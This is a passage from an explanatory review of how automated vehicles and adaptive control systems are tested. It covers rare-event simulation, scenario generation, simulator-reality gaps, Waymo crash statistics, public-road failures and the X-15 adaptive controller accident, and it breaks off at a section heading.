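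Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data are uninformative. Feng and colleagues discard the time steps at which the other vehicles' next actions would have no real effect on the chance of a crash. They first tried this on a simpler problem, training the surrounding vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible. The network learned when they discarded 99.3% of the time steps but made no progress when trained on all the data. For the test environment itself, the reward favours settings in which the weighted crash estimate varies least, which makes the tests more efficient.

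The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate with a margin of 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained environment | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
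| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests of the two-lane motorway in natural traffic. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests. In the trained environment it crashed in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times as often, but after weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within their margins of error. This agreement is good evidence for the method. Feng and colleagues also report agreement on the types of crash, which is weaker evidence because the tests in natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes, divided among several types.

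The method was also much less efficient than the ideal. At a crash rate of 0.32%, it would have needed about 9,300 tests to reach the same margin of error if all the weights had been equal. It took 91,000, so the weights must still have varied a good deal.

Feng and colleagues also trained a second version of the method, which shows how training can miss a failure region. Its training data came from the environment that the network was controlling as it trained. If the network stopped producing some kind of crash, that crash also disappeared from the data, so further training could not correct the omission. The result was an underestimated crash rate. The main version avoids this by collecting its training data under a fixed rule that gives the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1%.

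The test-track figures call for more caution than the simulated ones. A real car drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles, which followed simplified traffic models because the full models would still have required around 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of those vehicles by radio, so the crash rate reflects its planning and control, not its ability to detect other traffic. Even in simulation, the method varied only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, and not, for example, the weather.

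A trained environment is more useful if testers can apply it to other cars. Feng and colleagues tried theirs on a second simulated car without retraining the environment, and got an accurate estimate of the car's crash rate about a thousand times faster than in natural traffic. A car with quite different weaknesses could still fail mainly in situations that the environment seldom produces, and testers would then underestimate its crash rate.

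Later work has built on this approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a two-part examination for automated vehicles. One part tests how they respond to critical events such as a sudden cut-in, and the other, the Driving Intelligence Test, measures their statistical safety. Both papers start from a model of natural traffic and make the critical events more frequent. *Evaluation as Evolution* argues that rare-event methods commonly assume simplified models of chance, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic. Its method searches over the vehicles' whole paths and penalizes those that stray too far from normal driving.

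### Scenarios from language models

All these methods vary parameters that somebody has already chosen, whereas a language model can start from a description in words. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) uses one to turn the results of a hazard analysis into code for the CARLA driving simulator. It reports that in an evaluation of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% of the code had correct syntax, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% contained everything required. These figures measure how well the model translates, not whether its scenarios expose more failures than others would. About one scenario in twelve did not match its description, so unless somebody checks, a passed test may end up in the safety case as evidence about the wrong hazard.

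Chandra Shekar and Arab also report 100% coverage from more than 1,000 runs. Their index averages the share of bins tested for each of five parameters. No parameter has more than nine bins, so nine well-chosen runs would also score 100% while testing only nine of the 15,120 possible combinations. They separately report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative.

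Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, measured how often a simulated robot failed in layouts written by a language model. The robot has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. Their system, which runs on a laptop, uses one model to write a layout and a second to criticise it, and the first then revises it. The simulator runs the layout, and the results determine whether the first model writes a variation on it or tries something new. They compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, running each layout 50 times. The robot completed about 80% of the runs in the random layouts, but it completed fewer and collided more often in the model's layouts.

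Clutter may explain part of the difference. The model's layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes had more obstacles than allowed, while the random layouts varied in both numbers. Random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. The model's layouts also covered less of the arena, with obstacles mostly along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using them to supplement random layouts.

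The model's descriptions helped show what the hardest layouts had in common, often a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. But they weren't always a reliable guide to difficulty. In one description, the revision cleared a corridor at the start to improve reliability. In 50 runs, collisions fell from 144 to 89, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15.

These results don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the model was to write each layout. Testers can instead use the failures it finds to define a new logical scenario, such as a robot starting among obstacles, and sample that scenario at random like any other.

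### Combining guarantees about components

When engineers test a whole system, they don't use what they already know about its parts. Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver, a tool that lets engineers combine this knowledge with test results. Each component has a contract, which states what it will do as long as certain conditions hold. Engineers can support a contract with a proof, random simulations, or an assumption, for example that a sensor meets its manufacturer's specification.

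One of their examples is an emergency brake that measures the distance ahead by radar, laser and camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar is accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. If both the radar and the laser are within a given margin of the true distance, the middle reading must be too, whatever the camera reads. Engineers can prove this once and skip testing where both conditions hold, which is 35% of the simulated situations, so they can use all their simulations on the other 65%.

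Vin and colleagues compared this with testing the whole system for the same eight hours. Their second example is a drone flying along a wall in the wind, for which the guarantees cover 53% of situations.

| System | Whole-system testing | With component guarantees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | at least 91.55% safe | at least 94.59% safe | 99.8% |
| Drone | at least 99.61% safe | at least 99.81% safe | 99.9% |

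For the drone, the bound on failures falls from 0.39% to 0.19%. Almost all of this reduction comes from the situations that no longer need tests, since 47% of 0.39% is 0.18%. The reduction therefore depends on how much of the operating domain the guarantees cover, and a proof about conditions that rarely occur would lower the bound very little.

The proofs are becoming faster to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the brake proofs by hand, which took considerable time, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verified both sets, so engineers don't need to trust whoever wrote them.

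This quantifies the "relative verification" that Sifakis and Harel suggested, and it has the same weakness. The guarantees depend on the sensors meeting their specifications, which Vin and colleagues assume. If the drone's sensors missed their specifications in 0.5% of the situations where the guarantees apply, and each miss caused a failure, the 0.19% bound would rise by 0.27 percentage points, more than doubling. Both bounds also apply only to the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

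## Whether test results hold outside the test environment

A simulator can give testers false confidence by passing a car that would fail on the road, or a false alarm by failing one that would pass. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass rates or how often automated driving had to be switched off. Far more compared images, sensor readings or trajectories. A difference in any of these may not affect whether the car passes, but a small timing error can change the result when the car only just stops in time.

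### From simulation to the track

Testers can check a simulator directly by running the same scenarios on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a detailed simulation of part of a Californian test facility. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. A run failed if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

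Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 cases, of which about 2% failed. They chose seven cases to run on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. They left out one group of simulated failures because the equipment could not easily reproduce it.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Failures on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
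| Passed, far from any failure | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous cases. The cases it picked failed in five of eight track runs, and in one of those runs the car hit the dummy. Random choice would rarely have picked such cases. But the samples are small, and five failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 24% to 91%.

The simulated passes are harder to rely on. One of the 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation failed (7%), and 98% of all simulated cases passed. If the same rates held across the whole set, 6.5% of all cases would pass in simulation but fail on the track, and 1.25% would fail in both. Five out of six track failures would then be cases that had passed in simulation. The true share is probably smaller, because two-thirds of those 15 runs used cases chosen for being close to failures, but the five runs of the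 safest cases are too few to show how much smaller.

Some of the mismatch came from the track tests. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so someone triggered it by hand after watching a countdown, and GPS errors shifted the car's starting position. To separate these causes from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each run again five times. The simulated paths still differed from the real one by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst moment, compared with 1 to 4 among the simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

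The recordings also showed why the car failed. In four of the six failed runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the run that ended in a collision, it stopped detecting the dummy for at least a second. A simulation that gave the software the pedestrian's exact position would not have shown this.

### Small cars and their simulated twins

Track tests with full-size cars are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half-day for about 25 runs. Researchers who want more data often use model cars.

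In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy, or digital twin. Three neural networks each steered both cars using camera images, which the researchers degraded with effects such as noise, blur and fog. Of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, 58% had equally severe outcomes in both settings, 27% had worse outcomes in reality and 15% had worse outcomes in simulation. When the researchers instead used patterns designed to fool the networks, no combination did worse in reality and 44% did worse in simulation, probably because noise in real images weakens such attacks.

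Stocco and colleagues trained two separate copies of each network, one on simulated images and one on real ones. Some of the disagreements may come from differences between the two copies rather than from the simulator's inaccuracy.

They also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the physical track. They measured how much a network's steering varied when they ran it repeatedly with random parts switched off, a sign of how unsure it is. The car failed on the real track in 25 of 86 settings that it completed in simulation. Repeating only the half of the settings with the most variable steering would have caught 21 of these failures. The paper's summary presents the four missed failures as 5% of the 86 settings, but all four were severe, and they make up 19% of the severe failures, which is the more important figure for deciding whether to skip a test.

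A follow-up from the same research group, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), tested a small car in four settings, using the same two driving systems in each: the real world, full simulation and two mixtures. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves around a room but its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. One driving system was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used a depth sensor and a conventional planner.

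| Test | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, easy course | 0 of 10 failed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera system, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

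Simulation made the camera network look worse than it was and the depth-sensor system look better. The camera network had learned only from real images, which may explain why it failed on simulated ones. To find out why the depth-sensor system did better in simulation, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. It then passed all eight runs in both settings, so the real failures had come from detecting the obstacles, which the simulated sensor did better than the real one.

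Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. Eight runs are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 50% from one of 25%, but in this case the collisions also happened at the same place. But the method needs a real car, a real track and a system that follows the car's position, and it runs no faster than real time, so it cannot produce the thousands of runs needed to measure a low failure rate.

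### When simulators disagree

Two simulators can also give different verdicts on the same scenario. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in pairs of simulators. One simulator in each pair used simplified physics, and in one pair that simulator also gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

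Those percentages make the simple simulators look better than they were, because both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. If a fifth of scenarios fail in the detailed simulator, a simple one that reports no failures will still agree with it 80% of the time. In a cut-in scenario, searches with the simple simulator ran about 610 tests each and found no failures that the detailed one confirmed, while searches with the detailed simulator ran about 320 tests each and found 129 failures on average.

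Sorokin and colleagues trained a model to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only when the model predicted a disagreement. This raised the average number of failures found in the cut-in scenario from 129 to 177. They then took a sample of the tests that had passed after being run only in the simple simulator, and reran them in the detailed one. In the two scenarios for which they give figures, 20% and 16% failed. The method is useful for finding failures, but the tests it passes cannot show that the failure rate is low. Even the detailed simulator only approximated reality, and no real car was tested.

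A scenario can also give different results when testers repeat it in the same simulator with every value fixed. Engineers call such a test flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites an experiment by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time among the causes. A car that fails a concrete scenario 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single run, but less than a 3% chance of passing ten in a row.

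Using several simulators helps identify false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends confirming each failure in a second simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators combined predicted failures better than either alone. However, it checked the predictions against a digital twin, and Lambertenghi and colleagues' review points out that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with reality. Two simulators can share an error, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If both simulators show a radar that detects vehicles instantly in heavy spray, both will wrongly pass the system.

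An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* noted that a neural network may behave differently after developers convert and optimise it for the car's less powerful computer. Tests of the original network, even in a perfect simulator, may therefore not show how the converted network will behave in the car.

### Qualifying a test environment

No simulator is right about everything, so engineers try to show that one is accurate enough for a particular claim, a process called qualification. They start by comparing its parts with measurements. To check the vehicle model, they can send the same commands to the real and simulated cars. When Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did this with their small car, the simulated one travelled 30% too far, and its turns were 45% too tight to the left but only 14% too tight to the right. Checking only right turns would have made the model look far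 more accurate than it was. To check the sensor models, engineers can compare real and simulated detections of a target at known distances in clear weather, rain and spray.

Traffic is the hardest part of a simulation to compare with real driving. Recordings show how often other drivers leave a gap of 8 metres, but not how those drivers would have reacted if the test car had braked earlier. Engineers also have to compare complete runs, because parts that are accurate when checked separately can give inaccurate results together if their timing is off or their errors reinforce each other.

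Testers then work out which verdicts the measured errors could change. In simulation, the simple car from the earlier sections needs a gap of 5 metres at a closing speed of 15 km/h. Suppose measurements show that the simulated reaction time is accurate to within 0.2 seconds and the braking to within 5%. The real car then needs somewhere between 4 and 6 metres. Testers can accept simulated passes above 6 metres and simulated failures below 4 metres. Gaps between 4 and 6 metres are worth testing on a track, because the simulation can't settle the verdict there.

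These limits hold only in conditions like those in which engineers took the measurements. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the same two errors add 4.5 metres to the necessary gap instead of 1 metre. The half-second radar delay in heavy spray also falls outside these limits. A qualified simulator therefore needs a stated range of validity, just as a car needs a stated operating domain, and results from outside that range need separate evidence.

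This method is demanding when applied to Fremont and colleagues' results. In the worst case, the real car came 3.9 metres closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one. A simulated run would therefore need a distance of at least 6.4 metres to guarantee a real distance of 2.5 metres, and none of the seven cases selected for the track reached that. Testers using this margin would have had to call all five simulated passes unresolved.

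#### How much simulation can save

When testers can't put a limit on the error, they can estimate how often a simulated pass turns into a real failure. Let f be the share of scenarios that fail in simulation, c the share of those that also fail in reality, and m the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Then

real failure rate = f × c + (1 − f) × m

If nothing fails in simulation, the real failure rate equals m, the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. More simulated runs cannot lower it. To show that m is at most 0.1%, testers would have to repeat about 3,000 simulated passes in reality without a failure. That many real runs without a failure would support a real failure rate of at most 0.1% even without a simulator. At Fremont and colleagues' pace, the real runs would take 120 half-days for one scenario.

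Simulation can still make each real run more informative. Lambertenghi and colleagues' review describes a method called Sim2Val, which uses paired runs and a statistical technique called control variates. Testers run some scenarios both on the track and in simulation, then simulate many more. If the scenarios on the track turn out to be harder than average in simulation, the testers adjust the track result accordingly:

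estimate = track average + b × (simulated average over all scenarios − simulated average over the track scenarios)

The factor b depends on how closely the two sets of results move together. If their correlation is 0.6, the best choice of b makes each track run worth about 1.6 ordinary ones. At 0.9, each is worth about five. This reduces the number of track runs needed, but by far less than the factor of a thousand that the number of simulated miles might suggest.

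#### What the rules require

Guidelines from UNECE, the UN body that oversees vehicle rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator outside the conditions in which they were compared. UNECE's *ADS* (2024) proposed turning such guidance into provisions for the regulation now numbered 185. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety ratings, also combines simulation with physical checks. Its protocol allows idealised perception, so a good result is weak evidence that the car would have detected the obstacle.

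ISO/PAS 34506, a specification published on 7 October (ISO, 2026), sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment by assessing its performance, development and use. It covers both open-loop tests, in which the software processes fixed inputs, and closed-loop tests, in which the software's actions change what happens next. According to ISO's description of the draft, it can also cover set-ups that include real hardware or a real vehicle.

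Assessing the process and the use makes sense because an accurate simulator can still give bad evidence if somebody loads the wrong software version or runs it outside its valid range. But the specification does not cover validating individual models, such as those of a radar or the brakes, or evaluating the driving system. A manufacturer could qualify its test environment and still need separate evidence that the simulated radar behaves like the real one in road spray.

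### From tests to service

Waymo has published both scenario tests and crash data from its driverless taxis, so its tests can be compared with real service. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Twenty of these involved a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal (2021). Waymo (2021) says it left out crashes its cars would not face, such as those outside their operating domain.

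The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those collisions and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle struck the car it was driving from behind, and the result was no better than in the original crash.

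The crashes in the first group began with a human mistake, such as running a red light. A car that follows the rules will usually avoid them, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The responding role is a better test. Kusano and colleagues describe collision-avoidance tests of this role, which Waymo ran as one of several checks before letting cars drive without anyone behind the wheel.

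*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 18 contacts that happened in real driving and 29 that a simulator predicted would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Including the predicted contacts is more informative than discarding those events, but nobody can check whether the predictions were right.

#### The fleet's crash rates

By the end of October 2023, Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over that distance, these rates amount to about three injury crashes for Waymo and 20 for human drivers.

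The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which Waymo's researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It compares the fleet's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human rates derived from state mileage data and police-reported crashes, and counts all crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%, so their true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth to a hundredth of the human rate. Waymo's summary gives reductions of 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% each for those that injured cyclists and motorcyclists.

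Waymo has since published updated figures online rather than in journals. Its fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and EVwire reports a later total of 220 million. The crash counts behind the percentages are still small. In December 2025, Waymo reported 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, a reduction of 87, which implies about 7 crashes where about 94 were expected.

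The confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark upwards, and EVwire calls the result a modelled comparison. The largest reductions could remain large despite a serious error in that adjustment, but smaller ones are more sensitive. If the human rate were really 20% lower than Waymo assumed, a 92% reduction would become 90%, and a 55% reduction would become 44%. Crash risk also varies with the time of day and the location. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes newer research by Waymo that adjusts for both.

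Waymo staff wrote most of these studies, but the findings have some outside support. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Insurance claims do not depend on police reports, though Waymo employees co-wrote that study too. EVwire notes that the insurance industry's road safety institute and the University of Michigan have endorsed the approach, and that anyone can download the crash data and repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes in the United States. It compares only the mix of crash types, not crash rates, but its results agree with theirs on intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

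The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) raises a different objection, that cars blocking junctions or delaying ambulances seldom appear in the data because the reporting rules cover crashes. A fleet could therefore cause harm that its crash rate doesn't show.

#### Did the tests predict the rates?

The fleet's record supports the direction of the test results but can't confirm their size. The simulations suggested that Waymo's cars would avoid most fatal crashes in Chandler, and in service the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But neither Waymo study converted its test results into an expected number of crashes per million miles. That would have required knowing how often the cars meet each kind of conflict and estimating the new kinds of crash that automated cars might cause.

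The reconstructions also covered only fatal crashes, while nearly all of the fleet's injury crashes were nonfatal. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, so the fleet has not driven far enough to test the reconstruction results on fatal crashes.

To check whether its test results predict real crashes, a company could publish the expected rate for each type of crash, with a margin of error, before entering a new city, then compare it with the observed rate a year later. If the company had predicted four pedestrian injuries and its cars caused twelve, engineers would know there was an error in the scenario set, the exposure figures or the simulator.

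### Three failures on public roads

Individual failures can show what a set of tests left out. For the three failures below, the public documents describe what went wrong but not all the scenarios the company had tested, so the diagnosis is partly inference.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. One camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

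The tests probably lacked a scenario for what the car did after the impact. A collision-avoidance test can end at the moment of impact, so the car's behaviour afterwards needs its own scenario and criterion. Pulling over looks safe under a rule that rewards clearing the road after a crash, but that rule needs an exception for when somebody may be under the car.

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States when the bus has its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The federal regulator opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a case in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software fix it had installed by 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, said its buses had recorded 19 violations that school year, at least five of them after the fix. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board also opened an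 investigation.

Every American driver has to learn the rule for stopped school buses, so the gap was more likely in the details, such as the angle of approach or a bus that the car could see only partly. None of the violations that the district reported in 2025 injured anyone, so they would not have raised the fleet's injury rate, and a "no contact" rule would have passed all of them. To detect them, a test has to require that the car stay stopped until the bus's lights go off.

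On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in already congested streets, and Waymo suspended the service.

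In this case, the scenario was known and each car did roughly what its designers intended, but nobody had adequately tested the system at that scale. Suppose the staff can answer 90 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, every car gets a prompt answer. At 120, the queue grows by 30 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than three minutes. A scenario with one car and one dark signal would pass however often testers repeated it. Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

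A crash the following month shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. On 23 January 2026, a child ran from behind a parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit the child at less than 6 mph after braking from 17 mph. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The federal regulator asked whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. If the model driver starts at the car's own speed, as in Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, the comparison cannot show whether the car should have been going slower before it braked.

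## Testing a system that learns or adapts while it operates

The cars in those incidents ran software that changed only when the developer released a new version. If a system also adjusts itself in use, its response to a cut-in depends on what has already happened to it. Testers then have to test a situation together with the system's history, meaning the sequence of events that came before.

Suppose the car tunes its own braking. After each uneventful cut-in, it waits 0.05 seconds longer before braking the next time, and after braking hard, it halves the added delay. Two identical cars meet the same eleven events in a different order. One has ten uneventful cut-ins and then brakes hard, which leaves an added delay of 0.25 seconds. The other brakes hard first, when it has no delay to halve, and ends up with 0.5 seconds. If another vehicle now cuts in 6.5 metres ahead at a closing speed of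 15 km/h, the first car needs 6 metres to avoid a collision and the second needs 7, so the second car hits it.

Testers can't try every history. With ten possible events at each step, six steps give a million (10⁶) histories. At ten seconds per event, running each history followed by one cut-in would take a simulator more than two years. Twenty steps would give 10²⁰ histories.

Testing is a much smaller task if the system stores very little about its past. A car that leaves a longer gap after braking hard twice needs to store only whether it has braked hard zero times, once, or at least twice. If ten kinds of event can occur, there are 30 combinations of state and event, and testing those covers histories of any length. But this works only if the three states include everything from the past that affects the car's behaviour. A neural network that keeps learning can have millions of adjustable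 numbers, which nobody can reduce to a short list of states.

### Drawing histories at random

For a system like that, testers can sample histories in much the same way as they sample cut-ins:

1. Choose at random how long the car has been in service, based on the ages expected in the fleet.
2. Simulate that much driving with learning switched on, keeping the same owner and region throughout.
3. Present one random cut-in and record the result.
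4. Restore the factory settings and start again.

In the second step, the simulated traffic has to react to the car, because the car's behaviour affects what happens to it. Replaying recorded drives isn't enough, since a car that has learned to brake late will have more close calls than the car that made the recordings, and it will learn from those too.

If the car passes 2,995 of these tests without a failure, the zero-failure formula supports a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. This claim covers a random car from the fleet at a random moment in its life, whereas 2,995 cut-ins run on one trained car would support a claim only about that car as it is now. The amount of simulation is manageable, since with 1,000 hours of driving per history, a thousand simulators running ten times faster than real time would finish in less than two weeks.

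Testers can also copy a car's learned state and run several cut-ins from it. The copies share any faults, so in the worst case 300 histories with ten cut-ins each give only 300 independent results, enough for a bound of 1%. But repeating the cut-ins shows whether failures are concentrated in a few cars. In a fleet of 10,000, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every car fails once in a thousand cut-ins, or that ten cars fail every time.

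Random histories will seldom include the most harmful sequences. Testers can search for those using the methods described earlier, letting the algorithm choose the past events as well as the final cut-in. With the braking rule above, they would soon find that a long series of uneventful cut-ins makes the car dangerous.

### Testing recovery and the adaptation rule

Because adaptive systems are meant to cope with change, testers should also change something during a run. They could let the car's behaviour settle, reduce its braking force by 30% to imitate worn brakes, and measure how long it takes to meet its requirements again. They need to record how badly it performs in the meantime, since a car that takes ten cut-ins to adjust handles the first nine with the wrong setting. Restoring the brakes then shows whether the car returns to its earlier behaviour.

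Testers can check the adaptation rule separately from the driving it produces. They feed it sequences of events, without simulating traffic, and see how the braking delay changes. This is fast and can expose mistakes that a driving test would miss. For example, the rule above lengthens the delay after every cut-in that ends without hard braking, even when the car avoided a collision only by luck.

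Limiting how far the system can adapt can make most histories irrelevant. If the software never lets the added delay exceed 0.1 seconds, no history can raise the gap the car needs from 5 metres to more than 5.4 metres. Testers can then skip the histories and run the cut-ins with added delays of 0 and 0.1 seconds. This assumes that the worst behaviour occurs at one end of the permitted range, which is reasonable for a braking delay but often false for the internal settings of a neural network.

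### The X-15 accident

NASA's X-15 was a rocket plane that flew as high as 108 km and at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air but almost useless at the edge of space, so no fixed control setting suited a whole flight. One of the three aircraft therefore had an adaptive controller that adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it corrected errors. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

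Engineers had tried the concept on an F-101 fighter, which could not reach the X-15's range of speeds and altitudes. When they connected the new controller to a ground simulator with a full-size copy of the X-15's control system, they found that the controls had much more lost motion than the F-101's. The lost motion caused problems mainly during simulated returns from high altitude. The controller met all its performance requirements during seven acceptance flights. Nine pilots then used it on 58 more flights, the last of which was fatal.

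On 15 November 1967, an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment spread to the X-15's guidance and control systems, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, lost control at about 70 km and about five times the speed of sound. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. Twenty-nine seconds later, after three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began a sustained oscillation. The controller failed to reduce the gain enough as the air grew denser, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

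The controller was supposed to lower the gain when the oscillation grew. NASA found that the gain could still rise above the critical level in flight, and that mechanical imperfections and electrical saturation then made the aircraft's motions grow. The gain also depended on recent events, so a pilot's commands could reduce it at a bad moment.

The 64 earlier flights had not included this sequence. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only time a single pilot has lost control of a crewed entry vehicle at hypersonic speed. Even if the earlier flights had been random tests, 64 without a loss would support only the claim that the loss rate was at most 4.6% per flight. The ground simulator could run missions from launch to landing, so engineers could have tried a steep dive with the gain near its maximum,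 although they knew little about how the aircraft would behave in the spin that preceded the dive.

Adaptation also made some faults harder to notice. Pilots were generally unaware of failed electronic components, partly because the controller adjusted its gain to compensate. NASA counted this as a sign of reliability, and the compensation kept the aircraft flying. But when a system can compensate for faults, normal handling is weak evidence that everything is working, so testers need to record its internal settings as well as its behaviour.

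The controller was only one of several causes. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also blame electrical and instrument failures and oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and designed a replacement they describe as provably correct. Their proof is about a mathematical model. They also knew from the accident which conditions to simulate, whereas the original testers had neither that knowledge nor such a proof.

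### A neural network on an F-15

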